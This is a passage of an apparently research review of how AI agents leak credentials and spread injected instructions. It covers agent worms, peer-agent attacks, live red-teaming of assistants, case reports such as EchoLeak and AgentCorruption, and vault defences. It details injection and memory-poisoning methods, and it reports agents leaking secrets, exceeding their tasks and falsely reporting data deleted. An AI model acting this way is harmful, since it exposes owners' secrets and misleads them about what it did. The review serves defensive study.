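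The routes also differed in how far the infection travelled. In chains of up to five further agents, it reached an average of 4.8 through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through chat messages. A skill or web page delivers the same text each time, but each model rewrites a chat message, which weakens the wording. For example, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. All the agents in these chains seem to have run on MiniMax, the most compliant model, so chains of more cautious agents would probably be shorter.

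Once the text was in an agent's files, it stayed there through five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. None of the agents noticed and removed it.

### What the worm did, and agents that only carry it

In *AgentWorm*, the attacker's task was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or fetch further commands from an outside address. Collecting information could expose credentials, since the paper describes this information as including environment variables. But the test checked only that the command had run and left a file on the same machine. *AgentWorm* mentions stealing credentials as something an attacker could do next, but reports no leak rate.

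An agent can pass the worm on without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 accepted the text in 65% of trials and spread it in 55%, but ran the task in only 48%, because it sometimes recognised the stored command as dangerous when it was due to run it.

OpenClaw's own command restrictions produced the same split on a larger scale. With the restrictions on, the attacker's task never ran, so the overall success rate fell to zero, but 75% of agents still saved the text to their files and 70% still passed it on. Most of the company's agents were therefore infected despite the zero success rate, which left the company exposed to tasks that the restrictions didn't cover.

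Running the agent's tools in a sealed-off copy of the system stopped the spread, because changes to the files vanished when the session ended. The researchers looked for this setting in 82 readable configuration files on GitHub and found it in none. However, few of the files came from active installations, and people who publish their configurations may not be typical.

The worm could also spread more easily in the experiment than it would in a real chat. All the agents ran on one machine and exchanged messages through a simulated channel, with no people present who could have questioned why an assistant was telling newcomers to edit their settings. However, an adapted version also worked on another framework, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of trials despite a scanner that checks new skills. The comparable rate on OpenClaw was 91%.

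### Crossing from one platform to another

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether a worm that depends on one product's files stays confined to that product's users. They studied three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still fixing the problems.

Zha and Wang first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for places where stored text is later given to the model. It found 31 such places across the three frameworks. In 26 of them, the software presents the stored text as though it were part of the user's request, and models obeyed text planted there more often than text planted in the standing instructions. Zha and Wang call the difference substantial but give no rates.

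The most useful place for an attacker to plant text was the list of pending jobs that an agent checks on a timer. An agent that has written an attacker's text into this list will read it again at the next check, without anyone prompting it, and may then post a message that infects other agents. By the time the order-service assistant did anything harmful, the message that infected it could be days old and no longer in its context.

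A single message started a chain of three infected agents on each framework, and another chain that crossed between frameworks through a shared chat. The infection could spread without anyone clicking on anything or adapting the text to the new platform, as long as the agents read the same channel and kept notes that they would read again.

In one test, an infected agent read its own standing instructions, identity settings and workspace files, and sent them out through a messaging channel. Zha and Wang don't report whether those files contained any keys, but workspaces often do. In another test, an agent that could only edit files and send messages infected one that could run commands and reach the network. An attacker who wants a database password can therefore start with whichever agent is easiest to reach, even if that agent can't access the database.

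These are demonstrations more than measurements. The paper reports 100% success on both models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't give the number of trials, so the figure could come from a single run. It also reports, again without numbers, that automatically optimised text survived summarising better than ordinary text. If that holds up, defenders can't count on the loss of force that slowed *AgentWorm*'s chat messages.

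Removing permissions only partly worked. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but couldn't infect others. Without permission to write files, an agent didn't stay infected, but it could still pass the worm's text on immediately. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also left the agent unable to do much for its owner.

### Obeying a request because a peer made it

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful command from a user will run it when another agent sends it. The command installed malware that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The model received the command from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document.

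The paper exists in versions with very different results. The table gives the share of models that ran the malware.

| Source of the command | Early version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| A poisoned document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

These figures are percentages of models, not of attempts. In the later version, a model counts as vulnerable if the attack succeeds in any of up to 18 runs (six prompts, with up to three tries each), so a model that complied once is counted the same as one that always complied. The early version's direct test was also gentler, because it asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, while the later prompts demanded immediate action. The rise from 41.2% to 94.4% therefore mostly reflects a harder test.

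The change also weakens the paper's most striking claim. In the early version, at least seven models resisted attacks from the user but not from a peer agent. In the later one, only Llama 4 resisted attacks from the user every time, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted those in a document. Attacks from a peer succeeded against all three. It is fairer to compare the best single prompts, which worked on 14 of the 18 models through a document and on all 18 through a peer, a modest difference.

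Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but their experiment changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out instructions from other agents and return the result. It also received the bare command, without the pushy language that had surrounded it in the document. Either change could make a model less suspicious, whoever was asking. To isolate trust in a peer, a person would have to send the same bare command to the same agent.

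The agent that could run commands never saw the poisoned document, which had been read by another agent that couldn't run them. Each agent therefore had only part of the information it needed to recognise the attack. Some models would have refused if they had handled the whole task alone, but dividing the work prevented that refusal.

The experiment didn't measure credential theft. An attacker with remote control could read any password that the agent's account can read, so a successful attack is in some ways worse than a single leak. But a model that will run an unexplained command might still refuse an explicit request for a password, as several models did in the banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues.

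A smaller test suggests that the tools mattered at least as much as the sender. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. Attacks from the user and from documents still got all three models to run the malware. The attack through another agent failed every time, because the receiving agent picked out the address it needed and discarded the rest of the message. When the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three models.

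## Tests and observations of agents in live use

The agents in *AgentWorm* exchanged messages through a simulated channel with no people in it. Agents in everyday use share chats and inboxes with colleagues and strangers, and keep notes for weeks. Two research groups have attacked agents under such conditions, and others have searched the traces that working agents left in public. This evidence can reveal failures that benchmark designers did not anticipate. It rarely gives a leak rate, because the researchers seldom know how many attempts failed or how many agents held a secret.

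### Six assistants and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software that *AgentWorm* infected. Each agent had its own rented machine, long-term memory, an email account and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers messaged the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, trying to make them fail. Most of the attacks came from people other than the targeted agent's owner.

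One agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. The team planted emails in it containing a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. An outsider then wrote to Jarvis about an invented project with a tight deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when the outsider asked for the email containing it, Jarvis returned the full text, including the number. Jarvis had first listed six emails, then listed 18 when the outsider asked it to check for any it had missed.

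As in Rahman and Kim's experiment, naming the secret seems to have made the model more likely to refuse. The order-service assistant might likewise refuse to state the database password but then forward the settings file that contains it.

Another agent, Ash, gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to the outsider. The outsider had accused Ash of breaching privacy, said that time was running out, and specified the exact format of the list. Any of these could have led Ash to comply, and the test can't separate their effects.

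Ash also accepted a false identity. An outsider changed their Discord display name to the owner's and repeated requests that Ash had already refused. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number didn't match, and refused again. The outsider then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and gave the outsider administrative access.

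Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them found this route. A test confined to one conversation would have recorded only a refusal. The team suggests writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such IDs. The attacker stole no credentials, but someone with administrative access to an agent can ask it for anything it can read.

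In one test, a researcher emailed Ash a fictional password and asked Ash to keep it secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was. When the researcher asked Ash to delete the email, Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash had locked itself out of its mail. In a different test, Ash removed some researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone while the names were still in its context. An owner who believed a similar report that a real password was gone might see no reason to change the password.

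A slower attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a set of rules for the Discord server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When someone reminded Ash to check the date, it tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and passed the link to Jarvis unprompted. The attack in *AgentWorm* required getting its text into an agent's files, whereas this one required only a link there, and the researcher could change the instructions at any time.

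### Attacks that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed. In one, a researcher tried to make an agent broadcast malicious instructions to other agents. The researcher put the instructions in encoded text and in an image, and tried fake system settings and fake administrator tags. The agent decoded the text, recognised its purpose and refused. It kept refusing through more than 14 variations of the fake tags. In another attack, an agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after the researcher described it as a harmless exercise.

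Jarvis disclosed a bank account number in the stored mail to an outsider, then refused the same outsider's request to change it. It evidently treated altering data as more serious than revealing it, although for a password, revealing it is more serious.

Two agents on Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email described as stolen. An impostor controlling that account would have given the same answer.

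One researcher also sent Doug and Mira the same request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model. When they later discussed the requests in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying. Messages between agents can therefore spread caution as well as attacks.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that agents can fail in these ways and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so their eleven successful cases and five failed ones cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The conditions were also unusual, since few companies would give an assistant unrestricted use of the command line. However, scheduled tasks often failed to run and people started most of the agents' actions, so the agents had less opportunity to cause trouble on their own than they might have elsewhere.

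### A network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages and traded goods. They had weeks of conversation history by the time of the tests.

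In the test most similar to the laboratory worms, the attacker sent one agent a message that presented the attack as a relay game. The agent was to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it to the attacker, and pass the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

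Microsoft later wrote that such messages spread through "100+ agents", but in the original report that is the number of agents on the whole platform, and the number for the test is six. Six successes in a row are compatible with a true compliance rate as low as about 61%. The message also told each agent to choose only one successor, so R, the average number of new infections per infected agent, could not exceed 1. The attack could therefore continue, but without infecting a growing number of agents at each step as the worms in the simulated towns did.

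In another test, the attacker told an agent called Charlie that it was the "onboarding buddy" of an agent called Bob and should report back on Bob's setup. Charlie wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding the message, and over five messages Bob disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Charlie passed the answers to the attacker. A filter that searched Bob's incoming messages for the attacker's wording would have found nothing, because Charlie had written them.

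The attacker also deceived agents that tried to check a story. Three accounts with official-sounding names wrote to agents about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging and a summary of each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. He et al. found the same weakness when accomplices confirmed an impostor's story. In the audit attack, the attacker only had to register the accomplices' accounts in the ordinary way.

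Microsoft Research says that "many" agents complied and some refused, but gives no rates. The data it describes included no passwords or keys, which models disclosed less readily than personal details in other experiments.

Some agents became more cautious during the tests. One wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the manifesto contributed without a comparison group of agents that never saw it. Changes in the agents' behavior also make the results difficult to interpret. Researchers can't reset the agents after every run as they can in a sandbox, so each attack can change the agents that face the next one, and an attack that fails in the third week might have succeeded in the first.

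### Key patterns on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents can post, though people set them up and run them. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed a public archive of nine days of activity, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They didn't attack or contact any agent. They found 572 matches for API key patterns, posted by 101 agents.

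A match means only that a string looks like a key, for example because it starts with the same letters as a certain company's keys. It could be a working key, a revoked one, a made-up example or a placeholder from a setup guide. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether any of the keys worked, unlike Demir and colleagues, who checked keys found on websites. The number of different keys may also be much lower than 572, because 51.2% of the comments on Moltbook were exact duplicates. The 101 agents are about 0.4% of the total, but this isn't a leak rate, because nobody knows how many of the others had a key to reveal.

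The scan covered eight kinds of sensitive information and produced 25,376 matches. One agent accounted for 8,118 of them (32%), which were environment variables, network addresses and internal web addresses. A family of at least seven agents with related names accounted for another 1,443 environment variables. The paper doesn't break down API keys by agent, so it's unclear whether they are as concentrated.

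Zhang and colleagues suggest that some operators were running automated tools to extract credentials from other agents. That's possible, but the scan counted only what each agent posted, so an agent that kept posting technical logs could produce the same pattern.

The archive can't show who, if anyone, copied a posted key, or why the agent posted it. Another agent may have tricked it into posting the key, its owner may have told it to, or it may have pasted code without noticing the key. The owner of a real key should revoke it in any case, because anyone could read the posts.

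The paper also concludes that social engineering works better on Moltbook than technical attacks do. Its keyword search classified 31.9% of 15,915 suspected attacks as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection, but these are shares of attempts and don't show which succeeded. Its other evidence is that the four highest-scoring posts, with between 585,886 and 730,718 points each, were social engineering. Those scores are a poor measure of how many agents the posts persuaded, because they are many times the number of agents on the network and another popular post described a flaw in the voting system. The posts also urged agents to free themselves from human control, which is very different from asking for a password.

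Planted credentials can show whether anyone uses a leaked secret. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and credentials that would raise an alarm when used. Third parties opened some of the addresses and used some of the Amazon cloud credentials. The leaks came from the services that handled the prompts, not from agents, but a similar test on a network like Moltbook would show whether strangers collect the keys that agents post.

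### Credentials in published skills

Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that developers had published on a marketplace and ran them in a sandbox. They found credential problems in 520 (3.1%), of which they judged 437 to be careless and 83 malicious. One malicious skill, advertised as a weather forecast tool, sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

This table divides the 520 skills by whether they leaked in normal use, under attack (when they read hostile text) or both.

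| When the skill leaked | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack, but at most once in normal use | 237 | 0 |
| Both under attack and in normal use | 19 | 72 |
| In normal use only | 181 | 11 |

Of the 437 careless skills, 200 (46%) leaked in normal use, without any attacker. The true share may be higher, because a skill had to leak in two of three normal runs to count as leaking in normal use, but in only one of three runs to count as leaking under attack. A skill that leaked in a third of its runs, regardless of what it read, would land in the first row, as leaking only under attack, about half the time.

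Elsewhere, the paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked "during normal execution". In the table, at most 283 leaked in two or more of the normal runs, so the 466 probably include skills that leaked in only one normal run or only in runs with hostile text.

Most of these leaks only exposed the credential. In 394 skills, it appeared in printed output, which doesn't by itself send it to an outsider. Only 68 skills, or 0.4% of the sample, sent credentials to an attacker. Both figures are counts of skills, regardless of how many users each has, so they don't show how many people were affected.

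After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, the marketplace removed all the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had written a credential into a skill. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those skills.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also expose credentials during ordinary work, without an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The order-service assistant does the same on a smaller scale. Udinmwen also reports that agents ignore past warnings, as one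 would expect if corrections don't carry over between sessions.

The story relies partly on the assistant's own admission, and other assistants have reported actions they never took. The article's tags also name AI Scout, a product from the security company NordLayer. According to Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026), it shows companies which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use, so NordLayer benefits from stories about careless assistants. This commercial interest is no reason to reject the account, but a single incident can't show how common such leaks are.

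Searches of public code show that this kind of exposure is widespread. When developers approve a command in Claude Code and tell it not to ask again, it saves the command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Some developers publish that file with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public code repositories. Sources disagree about another figure, 1,122, which The Hacker News gives as the number of public copies of the file and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives as the number of secrets in them. The leak comes from how ordinary software stores commands, so training the model to resist attackers would not prevent it.

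Developers also write credentials into the instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* found database passwords and payment keys in such files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Perhaps developers treat these files as private notes to a machine and forget that they publish them with the rest of the project.

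Agents sometimes create the route by which data leaks. Developers had asked coding agents to show pictures of a page before and after a change, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images to a proposed change. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the agents created new public repositories for the screenshots and linked to them. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, puts the number of affected organisations at more than 300. The images included billing records and an internal payments console. They weren't credentials, but an agent could publish a screenshot showing a key in the same way, and tools that search text for secrets would miss it. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal account, so a check of the company's own repositories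 wouldn't find it.

GitGuardian came closest to a controlled comparison by studying commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that in 2025, commits made with AI tools leaked secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers. The tools may cause the difference, but their users may also be less experienced or save more code at a time. GitGuardian, Apiiro and Radware all sell security products, so they have a reason to look for and publicise large numbers.

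## Reported vulnerabilities and thefts

Case reports follow a single attack through a real product, from the attacker's text to the stolen data. They differ in how much they prove, and there are roughly three grades:

- **Demonstration:** a researcher carries out the attack on accounts or data set up for the purpose.
- **Confirmed flaw:** the maker also accepts that its product was at fault and fixes it.
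- **Theft:** an attacker takes something from people who never agreed to a test.

Some cases don't fit neatly, because a maker may change a product while denying that anything was wrong with it.

### AgentCorruption

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), published by the security company Zenity on October 8, 2026, describes an attack of the same name on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests and asked it, in an ordinary chat message, to fetch data from an internal address and send it to their server. The address belonged to the machine's metadata service, which held temporary cloud credentials. The agent sent them the credentials, which the researchers then used from their own computer without needing the agent again.

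The credentials carried the permissions of the agent's role, which by default covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could list those agents, download their code, read private conversations and call agents meant only for internal use. They could also fetch the keys the agents used for outside services. Someone chatting with a company's public help bot could therefore have reached the company's most sensitive internal agents.

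They also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, telling each agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site before every answer and follow the instructions there. Cornelißen points out that stolen credentials expire within hours but a poisoned memory doesn't. Replacing the credentials would therefore have left the agents compromised. This is inter-agent propagation only in a loose sense, because the attacker used stolen credentials to move between agents and didn't need one agent to persuade another.

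Zenity reported the access to the metadata service on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12. In February Amazon switched new agents to a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires the caller to first obtain a token in a separate request. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes this version as much harder to exploit with a simple web request, though an agent that can run shell commands could presumably make both requests. The broad role was still unchanged on June 22, more than five months after Zenity reported it, but by September 29 it no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch stored secrets.

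Amazon denies that there was a flaw, and closed Zenity's first report as "informative". *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that Amazon calls the access to credentials documented and expected, and that it advises customers to give an agent's role no more privileges than the people who use the agent. This defence is reasonable for the metadata service, because Amazon's documentation warns that any code on the machine can obtain the credentials. It is much weaker for the default role, which Amazon supplied and later cut back. The demonstration led to a fix, and Spcnet.it found no sign that criminals had used the attack.

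Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found much the same weakness in a toolkit that sets up AgentCore agents. The toolkit created roles with broad privileges across the whole account. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, says that Amazon then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are only for development and testing. The two findings together make it unlikely that Zenity's result depended on an unusual configuration. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports further flaws in AgentCore's software that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach credentials.

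### AI browsers

An AI browser has a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. It usually works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so it can open a private mailbox or code repository without a password.

In June 2026 the security company LayerX described an attack called BioShocking, which it had tried on five AI browsers and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user opens a page with a puzzle and asks the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 5 for 2 + 2. Its last step tells the agent to copy text from another page, which redirects to the user's code repository at work, where the text is login details for a server. All six agents copied the details and handed them over to finish the puzzle.

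LayerX thinks the agents believed they were in a fiction where the usual rules didn't apply. That may be right, but LayerX doesn't report testing the game with ordinary answers, so the redirect alone might have been enough to make them copy the text. The user had asked the agent to win, and copying the text was a step towards winning. The task-related pages in Wu and colleagues' tests worked the same way without a fiction. LayerX also doesn't report how many attempts it made with any of the six agents.

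This was a demonstration, since the login details were a harmless text file in a controlled test. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report and three smaller makers never replied. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeats this list. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, contacted the makers but also relied on LayerX for their responses. OpenAI's fix would confirm the flaw in Atlas, but LayerX is the only source for that fix. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so some results were already eight months old at publication. Newer models resist browser attacks much better.

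According to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, the security company Guardio showed that Perplexity's browser, Comet, clicked a link to a fake Wells Fargo login page and filled in the user's credentials by itself. The test showed, in a product that people could install, the same failure that Ahmed and colleagues measured with their fake login pages. In another Guardio test, hidden text on a fake CAPTCHA page got Comet to download a file.

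The Claude for Chrome extension runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that any other extension in the browser could fake the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. Training the model to resist injection wouldn't have helped, because the request looked like it came from the user.

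### Coding agents that read strangers' text

Anyone can report a bug in a public software project, and usually anyone can propose a change to its code (a pull request). Agents that sort or review these submissions often run in the same environment that holds the project's keys.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) demonstrates how an attacker could exploit a coding agent by hiding text in a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. When a developer asks the agent to review the pull request, it reads the hidden text along with the code. If it obeys the text, it acts with the reviewer's permissions, so it can open sensitive data that the pull request's author could not. The agent is a confused deputy, and David C's advice to match its privileges to those of the text's author would have prevented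 this.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a related weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude automatically on a project's bug reports, comments and pull requests, inside a workflow that can hold secrets. The software could strip these secrets from the environment before Claude ran a shell command, but the tool for reading files lacked the same protection, so the secrets were still exposed. Microsoft at least demonstrated the weakness. The gap is in the software, although an attack would still require the model to obey planted text.

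A similar attack reportedly worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The newsletter AuthorityGate (2026) credits it to a researcher named Guan, who hid instructions in comments that don't appear on the web page but remain in the raw text that an agent reads. The anonymous blog infosecge reports that Google's agent revealed an API key, and that GitHub's agent searched for secrets and bypassed a firewall meant to contain it. It also reports that Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward. If so, Anthropic confirmed the flaw, but neither source is strong evidence.

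### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an early case that Microsoft confirmed, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and documents to answer questions. The security company Aim Security disclosed the vulnerability in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

An attacker sends an employee an email, which the employee doesn't have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents that seem relevant. The email contains instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive material in its context and include it in the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appears on the screen, the employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the material to the attacker.

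The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions because it read like a message to a person. Microsoft published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said no customers had been affected. The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context, so it could expose credentials only if someone had emailed a password or saved one in a document. GitGuardian's findings about secrets in messages and tickets suggest this isn't rare.

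### Thefts with victims

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Installing one started a hidden program that looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the developer's computer. If it found any, it ran them with their permission checks switched off and asked them to list files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded the stolen data to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in these repositories.

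This theft is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, because the malicious program already had the developer's permissions and could have searched the files itself. It also collected some tokens without using AI. The assistants saved the attackers from having to write a good search program but gave them no additional access.

A theft in February 2026 more closely resembles the laboratory attacks. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an agent running on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a bug report's title could make this agent install an attacker's code, which could then reach the keys Cline used to publish its software. When Khan made this public on February 9, Cline removed the agent within hours but revoked the wrong key. Eight days later, somebody used the key that was still valid to publish an unauthorised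 version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours and was downloaded around 4,000 times. The thief probably got the key through the flaw Khan described.

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, the assistant that *AgentWorm* infected, and did no other known damage. It could have installed anything.

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools would let people with little skill make many attempts. But tools still in development may not work well, and their existence doesn't show that anyone has used them to steal a credential.

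### The permission that made each attack worthwhile

A thief gains little from steering an agent that can't reach anything valuable. The table shows what each attacker obtained through access that the agent's task didn't require.

| Case | Grade | Route | Excess permission | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCorruption | Demonstration, with a fix but no admission of a flaw | Direct injection | A default role covering every agent in the region | Mainly the software, though the model could have refused |
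| BioShocking | Demonstration, reportedly fixed by OpenAI | Deception by a web page | The user's logged-in accounts, open during a game | The model's judgement, with no confirmation step to catch it |
| Azure DevOps | Demonstration | Indirect injection | The reviewer's access, used for a stranger's text | Both |
| EchoLeak | Confirmed flaw | Indirect injection | Internal documents in the same context as a stranger's email | Both |
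| Nx | Theft | Requests typed in by malware | Free access to files, with approval switched off | Mainly the software, since the attackers already controlled a program on the computer |
| Cline | Theft | Indirect injection | A path from bug reports to the publishing keys | Both |

"Both" means that the attack needed the model to obey text it should only have read and the software to let the result through. Fixing either would have stopped the attack. Makers can usually fix the software faster and check the result more easily, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Zenity blames AgentCorruption almost entirely on the software, writing that the failure was "at the platform level, not the tool level". That seems fair as an explanation for the size of the damage. A model that refused to fetch its own credentials would have stopped this particular message, but a role with narrower permissions would have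 limited the harm from every message that got through.

These cases are also easier to prevent than the poisoned log in the order-service example, where the assistant has a good reason to open the settings file. An agent doesn't need access to a work repository to solve a puzzle, or publishing keys to sort bug reports, so its makers could remove that access without making it less useful.

### Why case reports say little about frequency

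Security firms publish the attacks that worked, and a firm that tries often enough will probably have a success to report even if its attack seldom works. LayerX reports success against all six agents, but a reader can't tell how many puzzles it tried before succeeding.

The publishers also have commercial interests. Zenity advertises a product that detects prompt injection and unauthorised memory access on AgentCore, the platform whose weaknesses it published. Microsoft, which found the gap in Anthropic's GitHub Action, has a competing coding agent. These interests affect which products researchers examine and how alarming the headlines are. If a critical flaw really earns a finder only $100, publicity may be worth more than the reward. The findings can still be true, and Amazon's changes to the role support Zenity's account.

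Repeated coverage can also make one demonstration look like several. SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and others covered the BioShocking test, and OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) lists it in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry accurately describes the harm as "potential", but anyone counting entries as incidents would include this test, which involved a harmless text file. The entry's AI-generated summary also credits the University of Washington, which LayerX's own report doesn't mention.

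Many thefts probably go unreported. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about them, and some won't know that an agent was involved. A thief who logs in with a stolen key can look like a legitimate user. In AgentCorruption, the agent's record would contain one strange chat message, because everything afterwards went directly to Amazon's systems.

The Nx and Cline thefts were discovered largely because the attackers acted so publicly. One group put the stolen secrets in public repositories, and the other attacker published a new version of a widely used program. A thief who quietly copied the order-service database with a stolen password would leave much less evidence.

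## Trials of defences

Defences interrupt attacks at different steps. Vaults and narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach, and rules on tool calls and network traffic limit what it can send. Monitors are meant to detect leaks as they happen, and training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

### Keeping the password out of the context

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault that never shows the agent a credential. The agent's code gets only the name of a connector, a record that ties one credential to one outside service. When the code sends a request to that service, software outside the agent's sandbox adds the credential. Requests to any other address go out without it.

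In September 2026 the team ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox, and all gave the expected result. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code held no key. The team found no keys in the environment variables or in 12 places where key files often sit. Three outside services that echo back whatever they receive returned no credential. Requests to the metadata services of Google and Amazon timed out, so the attack in AgentCorruption would have failed there.

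The trial produced no leak rate because the team ran fixed probes and never exposed an agent to hostile text. The team members also work for the company that makes the vault. They didn't test browser logins or redirects, in which a service forwards a request to another address. If the vault also released nothing to the wrong address in a browser, it would defeat most of the fake login pages that Ahmed and colleagues used.

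One drawback in the trial was that a misconfigured connector stopped the agent from doing its job. The connector put its key in the wrong part of the request, so the service rejected the call, though nothing leaked. A company with dozens of connectors has to get this setting right for each one.

Anthropic uses a similar design in its hosted agent service. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an earlier version ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials, so an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Now a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault for each call to an outside tool. The security company Pluto Security examined the service and praised the vault, but found that the default network setting lets the sandbox contact any address on the internet.

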